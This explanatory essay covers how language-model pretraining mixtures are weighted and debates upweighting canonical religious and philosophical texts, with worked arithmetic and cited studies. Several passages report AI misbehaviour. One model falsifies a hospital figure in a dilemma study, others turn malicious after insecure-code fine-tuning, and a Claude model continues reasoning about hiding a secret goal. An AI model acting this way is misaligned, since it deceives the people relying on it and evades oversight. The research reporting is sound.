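# Selecting and weighting pretraining sources by canon, authority and cultural significance

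## Pretraining mixtures and what it means to weight a text

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Companies and research institutes train such models on trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and computer code, and must decide how much of each to include. One proposal is to give philosophical, religious and other culturally important works more weight than their share of the available text. Developers already do this with mathematics and code. Experiments with canonical works are few and small, so much of the case for and against the proposal is inferred from other kinds of data.

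### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the training program repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model reads the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and calculates a penalty, or loss, equal to −log P(actual next token | all preceding tokens). If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have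 lowered the loss. For example, James Legge's translation of the *Tao Te Ching*, a foundational text of Taoism, contains the line "Governing a great state is like cooking small fish." Given everything up to "small", a model that had never been trained on any of the book would spread the probability over words such as "meals", "portions" and "potatoes". After enough encounters with the line, the model assigns nearly all of the probability to "fish".

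In the standard setup, every token counts the same in this sum. A sentence of scripture has no more influence than a sentence from a product review unless it appears more often, so the main way to make one text matter more than another is to increase its frequency.

The later stages are much shorter. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data of its Olmo 3 models along with the models, so their training is unusually easy to trace. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not yet behave as an assistant. Building it took over 90% of the total computing power.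 Post-training turns it into an assistant by teaching it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, then to earn rewards for answers that meet some standard.

Midtraining is the least clearly defined of these terms. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and finds no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), midtraining usually aims to improve skills such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. None of the 24 sources in Olmo 3's midtraining mix is a collection of philosophical or religious works.

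Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, giving a tradition's texts more weight in pretraining changes the set of characters from which post-training selects the Assistant.

### The mixture and its arithmetic

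A mixture is a list of shares. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, which sets out the method behind Olmo 3's mixture, define it as follows. The available text falls into domains, domain *i* holds *N*ᵢ tokens, and a run of *R* tokens takes *p*ᵢ*R* of them from that domain, where the shares *p*ᵢ add up to 1. For any one source, then, the number of times that training goes over it is

passes = *pR* / *N*

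Developers call one full pass through a source an epoch. For *k* passes, a source of size *N* needs a share *p* = *kN*/*R* of a training run of length *R*. Chen and colleagues use this share as a ceiling, *p* ≤ *kN*/*R*, because too much repetition degrades a model. In their example, code makes up 5% of the available text but 40% of the mixture. If the run is as long as all the available text, the model is trained on the code eight times.

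The composition of Olmo 3's pretraining mix shows the formula at work. The pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens and the mix 5.93 trillion.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Share of pool | Share of mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
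| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Upweighting a source is different from repeating it. The training run is only 64% as long as the pool, so a source that keeps its natural share gets 0.64 passes. Wikipedia and Wikibooks are close to that level, so about a third of their text is never used. Code gets nearly five times its natural share but only three passes.

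Project Gutenberg's copy of Legge's *Tao Te Ching* runs to about 58,000 characters without the licence, or roughly 14,500 tokens. In a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, one pass over the book accounts for about one token in 409 million. Seven passes, the most that Olmo 3's developers allow for any web text, come to about 100,000 tokens. To match the 0.04% that goes to Wikipedia and Wikibooks, the model would have to train on the book about 173,000 times.

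Upweighting can give a large collection a visible share of pretraining, but it can hardly do so for one book, even a long one. *Scriptural Statistics* (*Scientific American*, 1857) gives a count of 773,692 words for the whole Bible, or about a million tokens. One pass over it would supply one in every 5.7 million tokens of the run, and matching the encyclopedia's share would take around 2,400 passes. A thousand works of that length, at four passes each, would make up about 0.07% of the run, more than the encyclopedia.

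These figures measure a book's share of training, not its effect, since a model may well memorize a short text after seeing it a modest number of times. They also assume the pool contains the book only once, but the web holds many copies of any famous scripture, along with rival translations, quotations and commentary, and the model learns from all of them.

### Filtering, weighting and ordering

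Filtering determines whether a text is in the training run. For Olmo 3, simple rules about spam, length, odd symbols and language cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. The language rule keeps only English, so it removes a page with the Chinese original of the *Tao Te Ching* but can keep one with Legge's translation. The developers then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained, followed by near-copies and then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence of each passage. Ettinger and colleagues regard the number of copies as a weak sign of quality and accept losing it. The loss seems larger for canonical works than for most texts, since communities copy what they prize. Commentaries and translations that differ in wording survive deduplication.

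Defining a quality filter is also one of the ways developers' values enter a model without anyone stating them, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

Weighting determines how often a text that has passed the filters appears in training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw tokens, epochs, effective tokens and share of the training phase. Some sources have zero epochs because the developers considered them and left them out, so the table records exclusion as a weight of zero. Few developers publish this much detail. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias, news and articles in a residual row headed "Etc.", and an outsider could not work out from such a table how much scripture or philosophy the model had processed.

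Ordering determines when in training a model sees a text. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 128 billion tokens each, and introduced specialised text at different points. In their case study of code, the starting time often mattered more than code's share of the training data. A high share worked better when code was introduced early than when it was introduced late, and raising the share did not make up for a late start. It is an open question whether any of this holds for philosophical or religious text.

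By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues think a valuable source with few tokens may make no difference in pretraining and does better in midtraining. The arithmetic supports this, since four passes over the Bible take up 59 times as large a share of a 100-billion-token midtraining run as of the pretraining run, though still only 0.004%. The two positions are compatible, because Liu and colleagues had 196 billion tokens of code, about 190,000 times the length of the Bible. Keeping a single scripture at a high share from early in pretraining would require repeating it an absurd number of times.

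A mixture can also change during training. *Motif 3* (2026) adjusted its mixture step by step over 12.5 trillion tokens. In such a run, the *p* in the formula is an average, and two sources with the same average may appear at quite different points in training.

### Canon, authority and cultural significance

Calling a work important enough to upweight can mean several things, and they pick out different works.

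A canon is a body of works that a community treats as the ones to read, teach or obey. Suzuki and Carus write in *Canon of Reason and Virtue* that an imperial decree made the *Tao Te Ching* canonical, and that the word "King" in its older English title, *Tao Teh King*, refers to that status.

A source has authority when it is regarded as one to believe or follow, either within a tradition or on matters of fact. The classical manuals of Islamic law are an example. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using 38 foundational legal texts from seven schools, spanning 1,200 years. The schools apply different methods to the same sources and can reach different valid rulings on the same question, so a manual's authority depends on the school.

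Cultural significance is a work's influence on how people think and live, whether or not anyone treats it as binding. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) gives an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". An old woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". The phrase comes from the Book of Revelation, which atheist and Christian readers alike need to know to follow the story.

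A work can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. Aristotle's *Physics* is still on philosophy syllabuses and shaped European and Islamic thought for many centuries, but no physicist accepts its account of motion. It has canonical standing and great significance, but no authority on its own subject. A medieval manual on contracts may closely guide the jurists of one school and mean nothing to almost everyone else. The choice of measure therefore affects which works get more weight. Standard Ebooks' notes to its edition of Laozi's *Tao Te Ching* describe the book as one of the most-translated works in the world. A developer who weighted books by number of translations would favour it and overlook the manual.

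### Knowledge, reasoning and conduct

A developer who upweights the *Tao Te Ching* and calls the result a success could be claiming any of three things. The first is that the model knows the text, for example that it can complete the line about small fish and place it in chapter 60. The second is that the model is ready to reason in the text's terms, so that when a mayor asks for advice on forty new bylaws, it can argue from the book's view that multiplying prohibitions makes people poorer. The third is that the model behaves as the text advises, so that when it manages someone's computer system with wide permissions, it leaves alone what does not need changing. A model can do well on the first two and still fall short on the third.

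Pretraining rewards knowledge directly, because a model that has learned the words of a text predicts them better. Reasoning and conduct must develop through generalisation, and they may not develop at all.

Elmahjub and colleagues found that language models can write plausible legal arguments without knowing the underlying texts well. They gave nine models 718 test items. On moderately difficult tasks that require exact textual knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract, rates of fabricated content reached 73%. The models did better on tasks that human experts rate as harder, such as applying a ruling by analogy. The grading may explain part of the difference, because another language model did much of it and a missing condition is easier to catch than a weak analogy. The researchers recommend training on large collections of Islamic legal works, but they did not train a model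 on such a collection to test whether this helps.

A model may also fail in the opposite way, recognising the new Jerusalem in Blixen's story but being unable to say whether it hints at the old woman's approaching death or gently mocks her practical eye. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model tested on famous books may reproduce commentary from its training data, so that recall looks like interpretation.

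*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies the gap between judgment and conduct more directly, though with everyday moral norms rather than scripture. It gave models the same dilemma twice, once as observers and once as the person who must act. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can report the true average waiting time of thirty-eight minutes, or enter twenty-nine and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant consistently judged it right to report the true figure, but as the administrator it entered the false one in 20 of 32 trials. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

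*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models reported on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in advice scenarios. The correlation was only 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the study's 55 human participants. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between reported values and choices widens sharply once models run as autonomous agents with conflicting goals.

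In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the result most relevant to weighting pretraining sources comes from comparing two assistants built on the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta's assistant acts against its own judgment under pressure. The test detected no such gap between judgment and action in the Allen Institute's assistant, which was made with a different post-training recipe. Post-training can therefore determine whether a model acts on what it judges right. Because both assistants had the same pretraining, the comparison does not show how much a different pretraining mixture would have changed the behavior of either.

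## Deciding whether to favour canonical texts: the arguments for and against

A developer who gives canonical works extra weight has to use fewer tokens from other sources and judge which works deserve the extra weight. There are five main arguments for doing so. Most of the supporting work is about slightly different proposals, such as adding stories about well-behaved AI systems, or fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on the writings of wise people. Each argument needs an extra step to apply to canonical texts, and that step is usually the weakest.

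### Whether the assistant's character comes from pretraining

The argument with the most research behind it starts from the persona selection model and runs as follows:

1. During pretraining a model learns to simulate many characters, some of them far more probable than others.
2. Post-training mainly selects and refines one of those characters, and builds little from scratch.
3. Canonical works contain wise and morally serious characters who are scarce in the rest of the corpus.
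4. A developer who wants such an assistant should therefore give canonical works more weight in pretraining.

Marks and colleagues argue for the claims about simulation and selection, but not for the claim about canonical works. They treat post-training as a way of updating on evidence. In the notation of Bayes' rule, for a character *c* and examples in which the model learns to give answer *y* to prompt *x*,

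P(*c* | examples) ∝ P(*c*) × ∏ P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where P(*c*) is the probability that pretraining gave the character. Suppose pretraining leaves a flatterer four times as probable as a candid adviser. A post-training example then has the assistant tell a café owner that her business plan will lose money. If a candid adviser is ten times as likely as a flatterer to say so, the odds swing from 4 to 1 for the flatterer to 2.5 to 1 for the candid adviser. A second example of the same kind makes them 25 to 1.

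This account explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure code found that, in conversations unrelated to code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's software is probably malicious in other ways too, so the examples raise the probability of malicious characters in general. An internal pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters also supports this account, because it already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

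*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five groups of moral concerns in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). In all seven base models tested, each of the five had its own direction in the model's internal activity. Post-training changed these directions but did not create them. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the rate at which the directions reversed fell from 33% to 4%. Some of the directions may be faint, since the reported lower bound for all 35 combinations of model and foundation is a score of 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. The finding supports the idea that moral material comes from pretraining, but it also weakens the case for adding more, because these models acquired their moral concepts from ordinary web text.

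The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the emphasis on pretraining and argues that reinforcement and other post-training shape an AI's values far more. The café example partly supports this. If upweighting quadrupled the odds of the candid adviser relative to the flatterer, the two would start level, but one more post-training example would have a larger effect, shifting the odds tenfold. Pretraining matters most where post-training gives no evidence either way. If two characters would answer every post-training example identically and differ only when, say, a government asks for help postponing an election, post-training would leave the odds between them unchanged. Favouring canonical texts is therefore most likely to help in situations that post-training does not cover.

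Marks and colleagues think the pure updating picture is somewhat too strong, and cite evidence that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles gain new abilities. They are also unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI system does. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a request to help poison a city's water. When completing the message, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model usually put the odds near even. If some preferences lie outside the Assistant character, improving the characters in the pretraining data may not change them.

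Another argument against favouring canonical texts is that models can already predict famous works well. A model that gives "fish" a 98% probability in the line comparing governing a great state to cooking a small fish has a loss of only 0.02 on that word, so further training on the book has little left to correct. Defenders can rightly reply that predicting a text is different from reasoning with its ideas, but repeating the same words seems a poor way to teach that reasoning. Commentaries, disputes and neglected works have more to add.

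The persona account also gives a reason to be cautious about favouring old books. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names, which then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century and said that the United States had 38 states. Similarly, a model trained more heavily on Victorian translations of scripture might also pick up Victorian opinions. But the bird result came from fine-tuning on answers, and long pretraining on many periods at once may not have the same effect.

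Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories in which AI systems behave admirably. An assistant may need traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or coordinating with many copies of itself. No ancient text has a character in that position, though Buddhist writing on the absence of a lasting self, or Stoic writing on accepting death, arguably comes closer than most modern novels. Developers would still have to show that a model applies these lessons, written for humans, to itself.

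The main experiment in this area, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), varied the amount of pretraining text about good and bad AI behaviour and found that this affected how the models behaved, but it too did not test canonical texts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the experiment left open whether such effects hold in the largest models and survive post-training for reasoning.

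A variant of the argument favours putting moral texts near the start of pretraining. If a model learns early what a betrayal is, it may learn more about betrayal from every spy novel and divorce memoir that comes later. This less clearly supports choosing canonical texts, since simple stories about broken promises might teach the concept better than the Book of Job or the *Bhagavad Gita*.

### Whether the amount of text measures its worth

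How much text exists on a subject depends on who publishes, what sells and what spreads, none of which is a good measure of worth. When a developer trains on the web in its natural proportions, these factors determine what the model learns most about, so the developer should correct the proportions. If a work's long standing in a community is a better guide to its worth, the correction should favour canonical works.

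The skew seems to show up in moral answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, for phrases from the model's moral reasoning. Most matches came from high-volume web data, and answers in different languages matched different parts of the corpus. A matching phrase does not prove that the judgment came from the same page. The matches were also sparse, and occurred mostly in the explanations rather than the final decisions.

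*Could we make LLMs more likely to be benevolent*, a short online post, applies the premise to writing about AI. It argues that alarming writing about AI spreads more easily than hopeful writing, so models will underestimate the chance that AI turns out benevolent, and developers should counter this in pretraining. This is an argument for reweighting sources, but it doesn't concern canonical texts.

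In *The New Canon Wars*, Robbins, a former humanities dean, complains that language models process all writing as one undifferentiated mass, whereas a great book has a genealogy of works that shaped it and works that it shaped. Robbins's proposed remedy is for universities to teach people great books, which would not change how models are trained. Part of the complaint is out of date, since current models can trace the *Odyssey*'s influence on later works at length. But standard pretraining still gives Homer's words no special weight.

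Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered a rival standard, which is roughly the average of humanity's moral views. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him whose morality ChatGPT follows. Altman said the base model learns from all of humanity, good and bad (The Singju Post, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, 2025). Carlson objected that world literature contradicts itself, and asked why the Gospel of John should count for more than the Marquis de Sade. Altman pointed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models behave, and said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers. Later he said that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view". Fortune (2025) reported that he conceded nobody could get this balance perfectly right.

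The remark doesn't specify the weights, which make a large difference. If ten people in a group of a hundred write 90% of the text and approve of charging interest on loans, while the other ninety think it sinful, then support for interest is 90% when weighted by text but only 10% when weighted by person. Weighting by OpenAI's user base, which Altman also mentioned, would give a third answer. Canonical weighting would give a fourth, which need not match what living believers think. Many Catholics use contraception, although their church's teaching forbids it.

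Altman was talking about default behaviour and proposed nothing about pretraining shares. When Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI that was as strongly against gay marriage as most Africans are, he stopped appealing to the average view and said the AI should not call users immoral for holding that position. An average is of little use on questions where people hold opposite convictions, and canonical works contain many such questions.

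The argument about volume is right that the web is a poor measure of worth, but its weakness is assuming that a canon is a better one. Which books survived depended partly on empires, missionary societies, school examinations and who could read. The usual reply is that canonical works have held the attention of readers with very different interests over many centuries, which is a harder test than a week of clicks. This seems a fair reason to favour old books over viral posts. But a developer could also correct the web's skew without a canon, by cutting commercial text and adding more languages.

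### Whether models need stories of betrayal and temptation

One argument for favouring myths, epics and scriptures is that they make up for what cleaned data leaves out. They describe wrongdoing in detail, along with its causes and consequences, whereas developers filter out disturbing text and increasingly add invented stories in which everyone behaves well. A model trained mainly on such stories might fail to recognise manipulation or to explain why a decent person gives in to temptation.

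Greek myth has good examples. In Aeschylus's *Oresteia*, Agamemnon has sacrificed his daughter to get a fair wind for Troy. His wife kills him for it, and their son kills her in turn. Each killer has a reason that sounds sufficient at the time, and the killing stops only after a trial in Athens. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. A model could learn from this that a sensible person may distrust his own future judgment and arrange for others to overrule it. Stories about cheerful, reliable helpers probably wouldn't include this lesson.

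Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite danger. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company traced misbehaviour in one of its models mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Its researchers thought the best remedy might be more training on invented stories of an AI acting ethically. Marks and colleagues give an example of the problem. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the usual goal of a rogue AI in thought experiments. If dark stories make dark characters easier to simulate, it looks unwise to give extra weight to canonical works with characters like Clytemnestra and Iago.

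A reasonable reply is that the stories that worry Anthropic are about AI systems, and an AI assistant has an obvious reason to resemble those characters but not Clytemnestra. How a text presents an act also matters. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts explicitly asked for it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. A tragedy that presents murder as a crime may be similarly harmless, though the evidence is again from fine-tuning. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader guessed that removing text about AI would make models better behaved at first but also cause misalignment in less direct ways.

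A more damaging objection is that pretraining data is already not very clean. Most of it comes from the web, where a model can learn that spouses betray each other without any Aeschylus. The argument for myths counts against heavy filtering and replacing the web with wholesome invented stories, but it does not show that myths are better than crime novels or court reports.

To show that, a defender would have to point to something that crime novels lack. The best candidate is the long debate about the canonical stories. Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers have disputed for centuries what Abraham should have done when God told him to sacrifice his son. A model trained on the dispute as well as the story learns many views of one hard case. But then much of the value is in the commentary, and extra passes over the twenty or so verses in Genesis would not add it.

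### Whether wise advice needs wise sources

People ask language models whether to leave a job or forgive a parent. If a model's advice can be no wiser than its training data, and religious and philosophical traditions have collected unusually wise material, developers should favour that material.

A model can surpass its sources when its output can be checked reliably. In mathematics, for example, a checking program can reward a correct proof that nobody has written before. Advice is harder to check. Leong observes in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* that people disagree about what wisdom is, and that testing it usually takes many situations over a long time. No program can immediately verify that advising someone to forgive a parent was right. Good sources matter more in areas like this, where rewards are unreliable.

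Leong's essay, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, proposes an alternative to upweighting that could leave the pretraining mixture unchanged. A developer would train a model on the internet as usual and then fine-tune it in stages, including one on high-quality material such as published philosophy essays and another on people the developer considers wise. Finally, the developer would make a separate version of the model for each wise person.

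Leong's reason for keeping the advisers separate is also an objection to pooling canons. Principles that are wise within one system can become foolish when mixed with principles from another. Leong's example is Warren Buffett on getting rich and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development. Canonical works conflict in the same way. For someone deciding whether to take over a failing department, the *Analects* of Confucius might encourage accepting office and setting an example, while the *Tao Te Ching* might encourage interfering as little as possible. Combining the two carelessly would produce advice to take the job and then leave the department alone. Upweighting both books does not prevent this, although a model that had learned each one well might be better able to keep them apart.

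Another reason Leong prefers living advisers is that a developer can ask them follow-up questions, especially where the model's predictions of their answers are uncertain, and can have them reconsider passages where they seem to contradict themselves. Since this is impossible with dead authors such as Laozi, Leong suggests training a different version of the model for each main school of interpretation of their work. Leong admits that the choice of whom to imitate is subjective, but other methods involve similar, less visible choices about who rates the model's answers. Leong calls these assessments "hot-takes", so they are better read as suggestions than as findings.

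Even a model trained on excellent sources may not act on them, as Reblitz-Richardson's case of the hospital administrator showed. Giving extra weight to writings on honesty would have taught that assistant little. However, an adviser who does not live up to a principle may still explain it well. This supports favouring canonical texts for chatbots that only give advice, but does not solve the problem for AI agents that act on their own.

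### Whether believers and scholars are owed accuracy

When a Muslim shopkeeper asks a model whether her school of law permits a contract, a wrong answer misrepresents her tradition to her. A company that offers such answers to millions of people arguably has a duty to get them right. If more training on the relevant texts would reduce the errors, the company has a reason to provide it. Pretraining has to achieve less for this argument to hold than for the others, because the model only needs to know the texts.

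AI companies have made similar statements without drawing the same conclusion about pretraining. The Associated Press report *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes Anthropic's aim that Claude draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the persona selection model, told an audience at the Vatican that questions of right and wrong for AI "are not questions a lab can answer". By May 2026, Anthropic had met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion who attended one meeting, found the discussion rigorous. But consulting people is different from changing the share of their books in the training data.

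A sceptic can argue that giving a model a search tool would cost less than training it to memorize canonical texts. The model could open the legal manual and quote the conditions of the contract exactly. Search is probably the best answer for exact wording, which was the weak point in Elmahjub and colleagues' tests. It works less well when the model has to know which manual to open, or that two schools read the same verse differently. A developer could reasonably combine search with favouring canonical texts in pretraining.

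The duty to be accurate matters most where errors are most common, which is probably in texts that few people have put online. A developer who takes accuracy seriously would give little extra weight to the Gospel of John and much more to legal manuals, regional commentaries and the scriptures of small communities, which is nearly the opposite of favouring works because they are famous. Accuracy about texts is also not enough to describe a religion well. Webb Keane, an anthropologist quoted by Fauria, warns against treating religion as a rule book.

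### Conquest, caste and slavery

Canonical works also endorse things almost no developer would want an assistant to defend. The Book of Joshua recounts with approval the killing of everyone in Jericho except one household. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring peoples and leave them to their children. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu legal text, says the only occupation of the lowest of the four castes is to serve the other three. Aristotle argues in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature.

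Defenders reply that the same traditions produced the criticism. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, describes in his *Narrative* a master who whipped a lame young woman and quoted the Gospel of Luke to justify it. Douglass turns Christian teaching against the slaveholders. His book is on Robbins's list of great works, and a model trained on both Leviticus and Douglass would learn how readers of the same Bible reached opposite conclusions about slavery. This reply is convincing as long as the developer includes the critics and not just the oldest and most revered texts.

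Another response would be to cut the offending passages. This might appeal to a developer who wants to improve the assistant's conduct, but it would misrepresent the tradition, because the Leviticus that believers and scholars read includes slavery. Improving conduct and representing a tradition accurately call for different corpora, so a developer has to choose between these aims before selecting texts.

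### A secular or majority baseline

Some would say that a company with customers of every faith and none should not favour any tradition's books. The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should settle basic political questions using reasons that people of different creeds could all accept. By analogy, an assistant should reason in common, secular terms and treat scripture as one subject among many.

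No pretraining mixture is neutral, since developers already favour code and the web's own proportions favour whoever writes most, but these biases do not justify adding a deliberate one towards religious and philosophical works. A better argument for favouring these works is that what a model knows can be separated from how it answers by default. A developer could give a base model a strong knowledge of many traditions and use post-training to make its default answers secular, much as a judge in a secular court can know canon law without ruling by it. The extra texts might still shift the defaults, so developers would need to test for this.

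Weighting texts by number of adherents has a democratic appeal, and it is close to what Altman's remark suggests if one counts people, but it would disadvantage small traditions. There are more than two billion Christians and roughly five million Jains, so Christian texts would get at least 400 times the weight of Jain ones. That may be defensible for a model's default moral views, but it makes no sense for accuracy, since a Jain asking about a Jain text is owed as good an answer as a Christian asking about a Christian one.

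Even a thousand long works would make up a tiny share of pretraining tokens, so the space they take up hardly matters to the debate. But an addition that small may not change how the assistant behaves, which is a problem for those who hope to improve a model's character. An addition large enough to change its behaviour would give the chosen traditions the kind of influence that critics object to. The argument based on accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, because a few passes over neglected texts might add useful knowledge without much effect on the assistant's outlook.

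## Finding out what a mixture already favours

A developer who wants to add neglected texts needs to know which texts the current mixture neglects. Every mixture ranks its sources, intentionally or not, by how many passes training makes over each one. A sentence in a source with three passes gets six times as much training as a sentence in a source with half a pass. Filters also rank the documents within each source. Developers publish only parts of both rankings, so an auditor has to work out the rest.

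### What GPT-3's mixture favoured

OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a useful historical case because its developers published the whole mixture. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists five sources for a training run of 300 billion tokens. They include Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and WebText2, a collection of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to.

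| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

In this run, a source sampled at its natural share would have had 0.6 passes. Common Crawl and Books2 fell below that, and the other three sources were far above it. On average, a sentence in Wikipedia was used in training nearly eight times as often as a sentence in Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues explain that they sampled more often from sources they considered higher quality, and accepted a little overfitting (learning particular texts too closely) in exchange. They do not explain why one book collection got more than four times as many passes as the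 other. They describe both only as internet-based, so an outsider cannot tell whether either included Plato.

Ranking sources by their share of the training tokens can give the opposite order to ranking them by how many passes the model makes over them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, gives both figures for the last phase of training its Comma model. Code had the largest share, 17%, although the model went through only a tenth of it. *The Public Domain Review*, a magazine about old books and art, got two passes but supplied only 0.01% of the tokens. Passes are the better sign of what developers favour, while shares are more useful for judging how much a source can affect the model as a whole.

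WebText2 had the second-largest share of GPT-3's training mixture, and Reddit's users largely decided what went into it. In the collection's first version, a page qualified if the post linking to it had at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined an open copy of that version and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were under 30.

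DeepMind ranked the sources for its Gopher model by test results. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares seven mixtures on four collections of text. Excluding a fixed share for Wikipedia and code, the best-performing mixture was 30% books. One of the four tests measures how well a model finishes passages from novels, which presumably helped the books. A developer who tests mainly mathematics and code would get a different ranking, and scripture would rank highly only if some test measured knowledge of it.

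### How a quality classifier works

Before mixing, GPT-3's developers cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Most of the reduction came from a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their likeness to examples its makers call good. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developers choose reference texts. For GPT-3 these were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web.
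2. They train the classifier on documents from the reference set and from the unfiltered web, and it learns which words distinguish the two.
3. The classifier gives every web document a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the document belongs to the reference set.
4. The developers apply a threshold. Many pipelines simply keep the top-scoring fraction.

GPT-3's threshold was partly random. The program drew a number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. The probability of survival is therefore

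P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A document that scores 0.9 survives 42% of the time, one that scores 0.5 survives 2.6% of the time, and one that scores 0 has one chance in 512. A rule like this helps famous texts if it runs before deduplication. Suppose a psalm and a page of an obscure commentary both score 0.5. If the psalm is on 100 websites and the commentary is on one, the chance that at least one copy survives is 93% for the psalm and 2.6% for the commentary.

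It is natural to think that such a filter collects text resembling the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is mostly wrong. An ideal classifier's score depends on a ratio:

score = P(document | reference set) / [P(document | reference set) + P(document | web)]

The filter gives higher scores to kinds of text that are rarer on the ordinary web than in the reference set. If sermons make up 8% of both, while entries about minerals make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, a typical sermon scores 0.5 and a typical mineral entry 0.95, even though the reference set has four times as many sermons.

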